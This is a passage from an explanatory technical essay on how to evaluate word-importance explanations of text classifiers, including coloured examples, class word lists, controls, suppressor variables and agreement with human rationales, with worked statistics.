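In one case, a study found a neuron in a language model that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative, and the neuron became well known. Its values did correlate with sentiment, but when other researchers later switched it off, the network could still label sentiment almost as well as before.

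Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential for building understanding, and would always prefer an intuitive method to an unintuitive one if the two were otherwise equal. They accept that some methods can't be quantified, and that a picture which tests nothing may still suggest a hypothesis for another method to test. They also grant that a claim such as "an example with these qualities exists" is technically falsifiable, but they consider it weak because it reveals so little about how the network works.

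To show what they want instead, they take a vague hypothesis about neurons and strengthen it in steps. A similar ladder for word weights might look like this:

- Very weak: the model selects informative words. Nobody has said what would count as a failure.
- Weak: some reviews have high weights on sentiment words. This is testable, but true of almost any model with enough reviews.
- Better: removing the word with the highest weight usually lowers the probability of the predicted class. An experiment could easily refute this.
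- Strong: the drop grows with the weight, and it is larger than the drop from removing the word that a sentiment dictionary rates as strongest. This also names a rival explanation and says how to rule it out.

Two coloured reviews can support the weak version, but Shin and colleagues' conclusion is closer to the very weak one. Much of the disagreement about coloured examples arises in this way, when authors show that something exists and then describe it as a general property of the model.

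### How often authors rely on examples

For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues searched the titles of papers at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpret", and found 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a model. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Since only 67% went beyond anecdotes, at least 13% must have included both a quantitative evaluation and a user study.

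Quantitative evaluation doesn't always test faithfulness. Many of the papers with measurements (73) measured just one of the twelve properties that Nauta and colleagues distinguish, often agreement with prior knowledge, which concerns plausibility. Only 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

Practice was improving, though. The share of papers with only anecdotes fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed near 20%. An earlier review found that only 21% of 190 studies contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. But the search behind the 33% figure covered only papers with explanation in the title, whose authors had the most reason to check their explanations. Lyu and Liu's title mentions only text classification, so such a search would miss their paper. Papers that add a heatmap to a new classifier as an extra may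 well rely on examples more often.

Newer counts are hard to compare with this one. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a much larger database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They identified only 128 (0.7%) that had tested explanations on people. The search counted only papers that mentioned human testing in the title or abstract, so it missed user studies described only in the main text, and the true share is probably higher. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7%. They also found weak studies among the 128. Some asked participants little more than whether they thought a result was explainable, and others compared the new method with an obviously bad alternative.

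In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The team checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). By the same arithmetic as for the coloured reviews, this supports an accuracy above only about 72%, so the percentages for the papers are rough.

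The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Almost a quarter either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

### The debate in 2026

Moshkovitz and colleagues based a checklist on their counts. In it, they ask authors for claims that an experiment could refute and name "visualization as validation" as a common mistake. They also answer the best objection to such rules, that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that the builders of those networks could see progress because accuracy on shared tests went up. Explanation research has no comparable measure, so more trial and error may only add to the confusion.

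Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want claims to be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. They think methods that intervene on a network come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than heatmaps do, but not close enough. Changing one internal feature often alters several behaviours, and the same change can affect similar inputs differently. An intervention experiment can therefore also mislead if researchers show only the cases where the intervention worked.

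There is less agreement on how much room these standards leave for exploration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for stated uncertainty and comparison with explicit alternatives, but exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. That exemption seems reasonable, and a paper's wording usually shows whether it applies to a figure. A coloured review is exploratory if it prompts the researchers to count or test something, but it has to meet the stricter standard if they print it to "validate" a claim.

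### Making examples count

Random sampling is the easiest improvement. The author chooses a sample size, draws that many test texts with a random number generator, prints them all (in an appendix if necessary) and reports how many look sensible. This keeps the author from hand-picking texts, knowingly or not, and lets readers use the bounds in the table. A random sample of film reviews supports claims only about film reviews, so a broader claim needs samples of other kinds of text.

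If a classifier is right 90% of the time, 20 random texts will contain only two mistakes on average, so it is better to sample 20 correct and 20 incorrect predictions separately. If the colours look sensible in 18 texts of each group, they can't help a reader spot a wrong prediction. This matters for any display meant to help people judge a model. To estimate $q$ for the whole test set, the share of texts with sensible colours has to be weighted by 0.9 for correct predictions and 0.1 for incorrect ones.

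Authors should also settle before looking which set of weights they will colour, on which scale, and what "sensible" means. Psychologists adopted this practice, called preregistration, after many published findings failed to replicate. It keeps authors from adjusting the display or the standard to suit the results. But a criterion can be fixed in advance and still be too easy. Suppose that a review has 20 words, four of which express an opinion, and that a colouring counts as sensible if at least one of its five darkest words is among those four. Five words chosen at random would pass with probability

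$$1 - \binom{16}{5}\Big/\binom{20}{5} = 1 - \frac{4368}{15504} \approx 0.72.$$

Even a success rate of 75% would mean almost nothing without a control ranking to compare it with. A control ranking is a random or simple ordering of the words that goes through the same procedure as the model's weights.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed how much a control can change the interpretation of a result. They asked 796 people to compare explanations of two models that predict Airbnb listing prices and pick the model that would be more accurate in practice. As a control, some participants saw random numbers instead of real importance scores. All the explanations were bar charts in the same style, so nobody could identify the random ones by appearance.

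Participants picked the better model 61.6% of the time when shown SHAP values and 54.8% of the time when shown random numbers, so the advantage of SHAP was about 7 points. Comparing SHAP with the 50% expected from guessing would have overstated that advantage as about 12 points. Two simpler kinds of explanation scored 54.2% and 50.9%, no better than the random numbers. On one version of the data, the group shown random numbers reached 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants relied on the prediction errors also shown on the screen, since choosing the model with the smaller error gave the right answer in six of the ten examples.

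For coloured reviews, a simple version of this design shows raters each text twice, once coloured by the model's weights and once with those weights shuffled among the words. Raters choose the more sensible version without knowing which is which, so the authors' hopes can't influence the judgement. If the model's weights were no better than shuffled ones, raters would prefer them about half the time, and would prefer them in 15 or more of 20 texts only about 2% of the time. Shuffled versions are often easy to spot because they shade words like "the" darkly, so colours from a sentiment dictionary are a harder control. People may also differ about what looks sensible, so it helps to use several raters and report how often they agree.

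Even after all these steps, judging how the colours look doesn't measure the model. If the colours are sensible in 59 random reviews out of 59, they are plausible in at least 95% of such reviews, but they may not be faithful to the model. Nauta and colleagues point out that odd colours can come from a model that has learned an odd cue or from a method that misrepresents a sensible model, and looking at the colours can't show which.

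*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains this limit with a hierarchy from causal inference. Observations can show that two things occur together, but a claim about what would happen if one of them changed needs an experiment that changes it. "The classifier relies on the word 'dreadful'" is a claim of the second kind, so testing it requires altering the review or the weights and running the classifier again.

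## What does a list of important words for each class show?

A class word list covers a whole collection, while a coloured review shows the weights in only one text, so the list looks like stronger evidence. Lyu and Liu printed one for AG News, with ten "important" words for each of the four classes. Sports has "soccer", "knicks" and "baseman", Business has "stock", "earnings" and "insurance", and Sci/Tech has "bluetooth", "ipod" and "microprocessors". World is more mixed, with "olympic" and "oklahoma" alongside "missile" and "afghanistan". Lyu and Liu judged by eye that the words match their classes well.

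The list is better evidence than the two film reviews in one respect, because Lyu and Liu drew its words at random and so couldn't pick the ones that looked best. But a random draw represents only the pool it came from, so the list's value depends on how words are chosen for the pool and assigned to classes.

### How a word becomes "important"

Lyu and Liu call a word important if it has the largest weight in any of the model's sets of weights for a text. Every set has a largest weight, even if all its weights are nearly equal, so every article supplies important words whether or not the model has learned anything. An AG News article has 42 words on average. If each of $z$ sets picked its top word at random, the expected number of different winners per article would be

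$$42\left[1-\left(\tfrac{41}{42}\right)^{z}\right],$$

which is about 5 for 5 sets and about 22 for 30 sets, the two ends of the range that Lyu and Liu tried. With 30 sets, half of a typical article would count as important by luck.

The pool also grows with the number of articles. Even with only five sets, a word that occurs 20 times in the test data has 100 chances to enter the pool, and with random weights it would enter with probability 0.91. Random weights would therefore put nearly every fairly common word in the pool, including "the" and "of".

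Function words like these don't appear in the printed list. Their absence could be due to good weights or to the sampling, because Lyu and Liu don't say whether every word in the pool had the same chance of selection or whether frequent winners had a higher one. If all words had the same chance, the absence is only weak evidence of good weights. A pool of 20,000 different words might contain 150 function words, and 40 random draws would miss all of them 74% of the time. The evidence is much stronger if frequent winners had a higher chance. Function words might make up 40% of running text, so under random weights the chance of drawing none in 40 would be about one in a billion.

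The forty words are all nouns, names and adjectives, whereas a random sample of news vocabulary would almost certainly include some verbs, such as "said" or "agreed". Unless Lyu and Liu filtered the list, their model's weights probably do favour words related to a topic.

Other authors build lists by combining a word's weights over all its occurrences, and the ranking depends heavily on how they combine them. Suppose "the" occurs 10,000 times with an average weight of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.35, "striker" occurs 200 times with an average of 0.20 and a maximum of 0.90, and the town name "Oulu" occurs once with a weight of 0.70. Ranking by average puts "Oulu" first, ranking by sum puts "the" first (100, against 40 for "striker"), and ranking by maximum puts "striker" first.

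A word's average weight is unreliable if the word occurs only once, the sum of its weights mostly measures its frequency, and the maximum gives common words more chances of an unusually high value. Averages of attention weights also favour words from short texts. Multiplying each weight by the length of its text corrects for this. Printing the number of occurrences lets readers spot words like "Oulu", whose average comes from a single occurrence.

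### Where the classes come from

Lyu and Liu's model applies its word weights before it scores the four classes, so none of the weights belongs to a class. The class headings in the list must therefore come from the articles. "Soccer" is listed under Sports because it had a top weight in an article about sport.

This makes a good match easy to achieve. A program that picked any noun from each article would also put "soccer" under Sports and "bluetooth" under Sci/Tech, because that is where those words occur. It would also occasionally list words that seem out of place. For example, a report on security at the Athens Olympics could belong to World, which would put "olympic" and "greek" under that class.

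Signed scores avoid the problem. In *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, Hechtlinger (2016) trained a network with two hidden layers on IMDB reviews, giving it only the set of words in each review. Hechtlinger then computed the gradient for every word in every test review and averaged the gradients for each word. "Excellent" (0.096) and "great" (0.091) had the highest averages, and "worst" (−0.160) and "waste" (−0.117) had the lowest. The model determines which list a word belongs to, so a word of praise could have appeared in the negative list.

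When a linear classifier has a coefficient for each word and class, reading the coefficients one class at a time can mislead. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Unsupervised Sentiment Analysis*, trained such a classifier to detect hip fractures from radiology reports and listed the 20 words with the largest coefficients for each class. "Hip" came first in both lists, and the lists shared 15 words. Zeng and colleagues suspect that neutral words such as "hip" rank high because they are frequent.

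The softmax function allows this to happen. With two classes, the probability of a fracture is

$$p = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}},$$

so only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding 5 to both coefficients of "hip" would move it up both lists without changing a single prediction. Ranking words by the difference between their coefficients removes the ambiguity, and "hip" might then drop out of sight.

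### A control for the forty words

Lyu and Liu could have tested their list by removing the headings, shuffling the forty words and asking readers to sort them into the four classes. A reader who guessed would get 10 right on average, and 16 or more right less than 3% of the time.

Beating 25% is easy, though, since most nouns from a newspaper would do it. The readers should also sort control words from the same articles, mixed in with the model's words so that nobody knows which are which. One control list could contain the most frequent words of each class. Another could use tf-idf, a standard score that is high for words frequent in one text but found in few others. The closest control replaces each of the model's words with a random noun from the same article, which keeps the topic fixed and tests only the choice of word.

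If readers sort the random nouns as well as the model's words, the list shows only that news articles contain topical nouns. If they sort the model's words clearly better, the weights have picked out words more typical of their class.

Forty words in each list are too few to detect a small difference reliably. If readers place 36 of the model's words correctly and 32 of the control words, the difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 8. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% probability takes about 200 words in each list. Adding readers for the same forty words wouldn't solve this, because much of the uncertainty comes from which words were drawn at random.

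Readers can also fail to sort highly predictive words correctly. "Worldcom", an American telephone company, and "symbian", an operating system for early smartphones, were familiar in the business and technology news of the time, but many people in 2026 won't recognise them. Counting how many of the articles containing such a word belong to each class is a better way to find out whether it is predictive. The sorting experiment measures whether the words are plausible and the counts measure whether they are predictive, but neither result depends on how the classifier uses them.

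### Common words and rare words

Counting words has its own difficulties. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) examines them by looking for the words that best distinguish Republicans from Democrats in US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000. The paper counts word stems, so "babi" covers both "baby" and "babies".

When words were ranked by raw counts, "the", "of" and "and" came out as Republican words because Republicans had spoken more. Using proportions corrected for that, but function words still dominated both lists, because a tiny relative difference in how often a very common word is used is a large absolute difference. The usual remedy is to delete function words. Monroe and colleagues object that this would remove "her", which has obvious political content in a debate about abortion, but keep "Senate", which is merely common.

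Ratios have the opposite fault of favoring rare words. The odds of using "babi" were 5.4 times higher for Republicans, which makes sense, but the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times higher. Words that only one party used have infinite ratios, so "bankruptci" ranked as a top Democratic word. It was connected to abortion through an amendment to stop clinic protesters from escaping fines by declaring bankruptcy, but few people would call it central to the debate. Requiring a minimum number of uses doesn't help much, because the top of the list then fills with words just above the minimum.

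Monroe and colleagues' solution is to compare each difference with its uncertainty. Let $y_w^A$ and $y_w^B$ be the counts of word $w$ in two groups of texts with $n^A$ and $n^B$ words in total. They first add imaginary counts $\alpha_w$, which sum to $\alpha_0$ over the vocabulary, and compute a log-odds ratio:

$$\delta_w=\log\frac{y_w^A+\alpha_w}{n^A+\alpha_0-y_w^A-\alpha_w}-\log\frac{y_w^B+\alpha_w}{n^B+\alpha_0-y_w^B-\alpha_w}.$$

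Dividing by the approximate standard error gives a z-score:

$$z_w=\frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w^A+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_w^B+\alpha_w}}}.$$

The imaginary counts follow the word frequencies of a larger collection, and they pull every word towards "no difference" between the classes. The next table shows the method applied to made-up example counts from sports and business news, with 300,000 words and 6,000 imaginary words in each class.

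| Word | Sports | Business | Difference per 100,000 words | Ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 15,200 | 15,000 | 66.7 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| striker | 90 | 10 | 26.7 | 9 | 6.6 |
| croquet | 3 | 0 | 1.0 | infinite | 0.8 |

Ranking by difference puts "the" first and ranking by ratio puts "croquet" first, but only "striker" has a z-score above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the Senate speeches, z-scores with only weak imaginary counts still left some function words near the top. Imaginary counts based on Senate speech as a whole pushed "the", "of" and "be" out of the Republican top 20 and brought in stems such as "infant", "brutal" and "brain".

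Monroe and colleagues also ran a check that anyone making class word lists could copy. They applied a related method, which sets unclear differences to exactly zero, to speeches congratulating sports teams, where the parties have little to disagree about. It found only a few very slight differences, such as "football" for Republicans. A method that produced a full and convincing list from such speeches would be finding patterns in noise.

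For AG News, the words with the highest z-scores for Sports against the other three classes would make a strong control list. The score treats every occurrence of a word as independent, so one long article that repeats "croquet" could inflate that word's score. Counting the articles that contain a word, instead of its occurrences, reduces this problem.

### When a large coefficient marks an uninformative word

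The z-score handles each word separately, but a linear classifier learns all its coefficients together, so a word can have a large coefficient because of what it reveals about another word. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) made this problem well known among researchers who predict behaviour or mental states from brain recordings.

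The same thing can happen in film reviews. Suppose that reviewers use "great" once when they praise a film, and that some reviews also mention *The Great Gatsby*. Mentions of *Gatsby* are equally common in good and bad reviews. The count of "great" is then a signal plus noise, and the count of "gatsby" is the noise alone. With four equally common kinds of review, the counts are:

| Kind of review | "great" | "gatsby" | "great" − "gatsby" |
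|---|---|---|---|
| Good, no *Gatsby* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Good, mentions *Gatsby* | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad, no *Gatsby* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, mentions *Gatsby* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The count of "great" alone can't separate good reviews from bad ones, because a count of 1 occurs in both. Subtracting the count of "gatsby" separates them perfectly, so a linear classifier can give "great" a coefficient of 1 and "gatsby" a coefficient of −1. "Gatsby" would then top the list of negative words, although half of the reviews that contain it are good and its information gain is zero. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

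In brain imaging, the noise might be head movement. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* describes a hypothetical case in which one brain connection equals a test score minus head movement and another equals head movement alone. Adding the two with equal weights predicts the score perfectly, although the second connection is unrelated to the score.

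Haufe and colleagues' remedy converts the coefficients into a pattern. For a single output $\hat{y}$, with coefficient vector $\beta$ and feature covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$, the pattern is

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x\,\beta}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})},$$

so each entry is the covariance between one feature and the output, divided by the variance of the output. In the reviews, the covariance with the output is 1/4 for "great" and 0 for "gatsby", and the variance is 1/4. The pattern is therefore 1 for "great" and 0 for "gatsby".

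The coefficient of −1 was still faithful to the classifier, because deleting "gatsby" from a review changes the score. The pattern describes which words go together with a high score. It can be large even for a word whose coefficient is zero, if that word tends to appear beside words that the classifier uses. A list of coefficients therefore suits a claim about the model better than a list of patterns, which is closer to a claim about the reviews.

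The example is extreme because "gatsby" identifies the misleading uses of "great" perfectly. Words in real data do this less reliably, and their coefficients will usually be smaller. Still, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes a frequent problem in which raw weights fall on sources with no relevant signal, only because those sources help cancel correlated noise.

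### Words that share their weight

An informative word can also have a small coefficient. "Hong" and "kong" nearly always appear together in the news. If they always did, the classifier's score would depend only on the sum of their coefficients, so any split of a total $b$ between them would give the same predictions.

The training method then decides the split. Many methods penalise the sum of the squared coefficients. Giving everything to one word costs $b^2$, while giving half to each costs

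$$\left(\tfrac{b}{2}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{b}{2}\right)^2=\tfrac{b^2}{2},$$

so the words share equally. If the total is 2.0, each gets 1.0, and "seoul" with 1.5 ranks above both, although the pair has a larger effect. Five words that always appear together would get only 0.4 each and might all miss the list. Another common penalty adds up the absolute values instead. It costs the same for every split between 0 and $b$, so "hong" might get the whole 2.0 and "kong" nothing, for no reason to do with the news.

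A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it is uninformative. Monroe and colleagues' score doesn't divide credit this way. It would give "hong" and "kong" equally high values, so the two words would take up two places on the list but provide only one piece of evidence.

### Putting a number on a list

Several researchers have used measurements instead of judging the lists by eye. Hechtlinger used the averaged gradients as a classifier, adding up the values of the words in each review and predicting "positive" if the sum was above zero. The result agreed with the neural network on 24,907 of 25,000 test reviews (99.6%). This is the only measurement discussed here that compares a list with the model's predictions, and it shows that averaging lost very little in this case.

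However, it tests the whole vocabulary at once rather than the ten words that Hechtlinger printed. It also doesn't confirm the value of any particular word, although Hechtlinger suggests it does, because words that share weight can divide it in many ways with almost the same predictions. The network was also nearly linear, so the result may not carry over to models that respond to word order.

Comparing the words with a lexicon is easier, because it needs only a ranking. Li, Wu and Zheng (2020), in *Text Classification with Lexicon from Pre-Attention Mechanism*, trained classifiers that give each vocabulary word one fixed weight, using nearly the same formula as Sheikh and colleagues' NBOW2. Because the weight is fixed, there is no need to combine weights from a word's different occurrences. Li and colleagues measured the share of top-ranked words that appear in a hand-made lexicon of 8,222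 subjective words. The share rose towards the top of the ranking but was not high, which they attribute to a general lexicon being unable to cover the vocabulary of a particular dataset.

The size of the lexicon also limits the score. On IMDB, the top tenth of the vocabulary contains about 8,950 words, but the lexicon marks at most 7,651 words as positive, negative or both, so even a perfect ranking couldn't score above about 85%. More importantly, the lexicon itself would get the best possible score without using the classifier at all, so the overlap measures plausibility. The overlap is also a rougher measure than asking people to mark words within single texts, because a lexicon rates words out of context.

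Li and colleagues' other test compares a model that passed the weighted word vectors to a convolutional network with one that passed them to a recurrent network. On IMDB, the two models shared 64% of their top tenth of words, against 10% expected by chance. The overlap was 63% on MR and 56% on a dataset of subjective and objective sentences. Li and colleagues conclude that the method produces stable lexicons.

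The two rankings are less independent than they seem, because both models learned from the same reviews and used the same pretrained word vectors, which stayed fixed during training. Each model ranks words only by how far their vectors point in one learned direction, so words with similar vectors rank close together in both models. Comparing rankings from models with different word vectors would be a harder test.

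Agreement also weakened as the lists became shorter. On IMDB it was 83% for the top half, 71% for the top fifth and 64% for the top tenth, which still contains thousands of words. These figures don't establish how far two printed lists of ten words would agree. And two models can agree because they share a fault, such as relying on the names of actors. (Training the same model twice can also change its weights within a single text, which is a separate kind of instability.)

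Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020), in *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, compared weights with people's ratings of individual words. They trained a transformer on SST and traced its attention weights back through the layers to the input words. They then averaged the result for each word and matched it with its valence, a rating from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant) that about 20 volunteers had given. Attention has no sign, so they expected high values at both ends of the scale and fitted a curve:

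$$A_w=b_0+b_1\,\mathrm{Val}_w+b_2\,\mathrm{Val}_w^2+\varepsilon.$$

A positive $b_2$ means a U-shape. For 2,335 words from SST, $b_2$ was 0.283 ($t = 7.04$), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. A second model, trained on spoken life stories, gave a similar result for 660 words ($t = 6.21$).

The effect is clear but small. The squared term explains approximately $t^2/(t^2+n-3)$ of the remaining variance for $n$ words, or about 2% for SST and 6% for the life stories. Emotional words receive more attention on average, but a word's valence is a weak predictor of how much attention it will get.

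Gradient scores from the same models showed no clear U-shape. Wu and colleagues take this to suggest that looking at attention alone may be useful. But a gradient measures how the output responds to a word, so the difference could equally mean that attention looks more sensible than the model's actual behaviour. We can't tell which reading is right from the valence ratings, because the people who gave them never saw the model.

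Lists of news words have no valence, so they need a different test. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, devised one for topic models, which group words that tend to occur in the same documents without using class labels. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another. Eight people tried to spot the intruder among the six shuffled words. A random guess is right one time in six. If the five words belong together, as "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting" do, the intruder is easy to find. In one topic about legislation, seven of the eight people picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's five most probable words rather than the intruder.

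The test would be easy to run on Lyu and Liu's list, using five words from one column and one from another. Chang and colleagues first removed proper nouns, because early participants needed too much general knowledge. Doing the same here would remove at least a dozen of the forty news words. Random nouns from the same articles would again be the control, since a Sci/Tech word stands out among almost any five words about sport.

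Word intrusion tests whether the words in a list belong together, but not whether they belong under their heading. Ten sports words would pass just as easily if they were listed under Business. A classifier's accuracy is not a substitute for the test either. When Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopaedia articles, the models that predicted unseen documents better often had topics that people found less coherent.

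## Do the highlighted words match those that people highlight?

Researchers can give people the same texts as the classifier and ask them to mark the words that justify each label, rather than rate words in isolation. The marked words form a human rationale, and researchers score the classifier's word weights by how well the highly weighted words match it.

### How people mark a review

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) collected the best-known rationales for *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They wanted a classifier to learn from fewer examples by also learning why a person had chosen each label. One of them marked 1,800 full film reviews, highlighting between eight and nine phrases in each on average. The written guidelines asked annotators to highlight what would most strongly tell someone to see the film or not to see it, and told them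 not to search for every such phrase. Adding the marks to the training data raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

Zaidan and colleagues compared how four people marked the same 100 reviews. On average, each person marked between 5.0 and 11.4 phrases per review. The most thorough annotator marked 80% of the phrases that the least thorough one did, but the least thorough marked only 40% of the most thorough one's phrases, even though a single shared word counted as a match. People also read the same phrase in opposite ways. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, and another marked part of it as a reason to call the same review negative.

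DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, combined these reviews and six other datasets with rationales into one benchmark. Since Zaidan's annotators could stop early, a model might lose points for finding a good word that the annotator had skipped. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid two people to go through the 200 test reviews again and mark all the evidence. According to *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), the original rationales cover 7.2% of the words and the new ones 31.4%. About 7% of randomly highlighted words would therefore be correct by the original rationales and 31% by the new ones, so scores against the two sets aren't comparable.

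### Scoring one sentence

For example, a person might mark "a joy to watch" in the sentence "the script is thin but the cast is a joy to watch", which is labelled positive. The table shows the eight highest-weighted words in an invented model.

| Rank | Word | In the rationale? | Share correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | joy | yes | 1/1 |
| 2 | thin | no | 1/2 |
| 3 | watch | yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | cast | no | 2/4 |
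| 5 | but | no | 2/5 |
| 6 | a | yes | 3/6 |
| 7 | script | no | 3/7 |
| 8 | to | yes | 4/8 |

If the model highlights its top three words, its token precision $P$ (the share of highlighted words that the person marked) is 2/3. Its token recall $R$ (the share of marked words that it highlighted) is 2/4. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2}}{\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{2}}\approx 0.57.$$

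Random highlighting also earns some F1, and it earns more when the rationale is long. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The person and the model agree on 9 of the 12 words, two that both chose and seven that both left out, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.75. If each had chosen the same number of words at random, the expected agreement $p_e$ would be 0.583. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.75-0.583}{1-0.583}=0.40,$$

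where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

The span score in ERASER compares whole phrases. It divides the number of words two spans share by the number they cover together, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. If a person marks "a joy to watch" and the model marks only "joy" and "watch", each of the model's spans shares one word out of four with the phrase (0.25), so neither matches and the model scores zero. Marking "joy to watch" would have counted as a match (0.75). Weights that favour single content words do badly on this score because people tend to mark phrases.

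All these scores depend on where the highlighting stops. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) needs no cut-off because it uses the whole ranking. One common way to compute it is to average the precision at each word of the rationale, which here gives $(1+0.67+0.5+0.5)/4 \approx 0.67$. A random order of these twelve words would score 0.46 on average. That is higher than the proportion of words the person marked, which is one third, because luck has more influence in a short text.

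"Thin" counts as an error in all of these scores, because the person was justifying a positive label and so didn't highlight it. Lyu and Liu's model would therefore lose precision for picking out both praise and criticism, as it is meant to.

### Comparisons with attention weights

On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of one classifier in several ways. The attention weights matched the human rationales best, with an AUPRC of 0.417. Gradients reached 0.385, LIME 0.280 and random scores 0.259. (LIME came first when they deleted the top words and measured the effect on the prediction, which is a different test.)

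The random scores are needed to interpret such numbers. On the benchmark's commonsense questions, LIME did worse than chance, reaching 0.544 while random scores reached 0.594, even though its result was far higher than the 0.280 it reached on film reviews.

Agreement between people should show how high a model could reasonably score. For the new film-review rationales, DeYoung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 and an F1 of 0.80, but they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks. With only two annotators, a majority presumably means that both marked the word. Recall is then almost perfect by construction (it was 0.99), so the precision of 0.69 is more informative. It would mean that each person left out about three in ten of the words the other marked, on average, and that comparing the two people directly would give an average F1 of at most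 0.69.

Sen and colleagues made a similar comparison for Yelp reviews in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* (2020). They asked crowdworkers to mark the words they focused on while classifying a review, and compared the marks with the attention weights of neural classifiers. They measured the overlap in words, and also compared the kinds of words selected and how far the words' sentiment depended on context. The last two comparisons can reveal a similarity that overlap misses, for example if a person marks "superb" and the network gives more weight to "delicious". Sen and colleagues described their study as the first quantitative assessment of its kind, although Pappas and Popescu-Belis had already published a crowdsourced dataset on the same subject in *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification* (2016).

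A model can be more accurate without its attention being more similar to people's. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) compares three kinds of network with human readers at answering questions about a text. Among the recurrent and convolutional networks, those whose attention was more similar to people's also performed better. The transformer XLNet performed best, but the study found no such relationship between its attention and its performance.

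### When a language model is the classifier

Recent comparisons often have a language model classify a text and then name the important words. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) does this with four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and a later version includes Gemma3 and Qwen3.

The models classified short English film-review sentences almost perfectly, and the kappa between their chosen words and the human rationales was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. News articles about forced labour were harder, with kappas of 0.12 to 0.17 for passages about the abuse of vulnerable workers and 0.21 to 0.48 for passages about excessive overtime, where words such as "hours" are an obvious cue. For evidence about climate claims, the kappas were 0.12 to 0.24. The three human annotators had an average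 kappa of only 0.36 with one another on that task, so much of the disagreement may come from the task itself.

Here too, higher agreement with people did not always come with higher accuracy. Gemma3 had the highest agreement overall, but its average classification score on the forced-labour articles was the lowest of the four models (0.52, against 0.62 for Mistral).

Some researchers now also use language models to produce the reference rationales. *LIME-LLM* (2026) tested a prompt for this on 30 film-review sentences with human marks, then used it to mark about 6,000 more. In the test, the model's marks had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77, for an F1 of 0.66. At that precision, the human annotator would have left out roughly four in ten of the words the model marked. A classifier could also score well against the new reference by making the same choices as the language model.

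Language models may also be unreliable judges of finished rationales. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether passages extracted from human-rights cases were enough to support the outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair, with kappas between 0.2 and 0.4, and even that estimate is unreliable because it comes from only 30 documents. The models also often disagreed with one another about the same document.

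### Why agreement can't establish faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg object to using any of these scores to test faithfulness. People who mark a review don't know how the model reached its prediction, so their marks show only what they think it should use. Since the model may use something else, a match shows that the weights are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

There is good evidence that a model may use words other than those people highlight. Zaidan and colleagues trained one classifier on reviews with the highlighted phrases removed and another on those phrases alone. Both did worse than a classifier trained on whole reviews, but the one trained without the highlighted phrases did better than the one trained only on them. This is less surprising given that the highlighted phrases are a small part of each review and the test reviews were complete. Still, the unhighlighted words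 clearly carry evidence that a classifier can learn.

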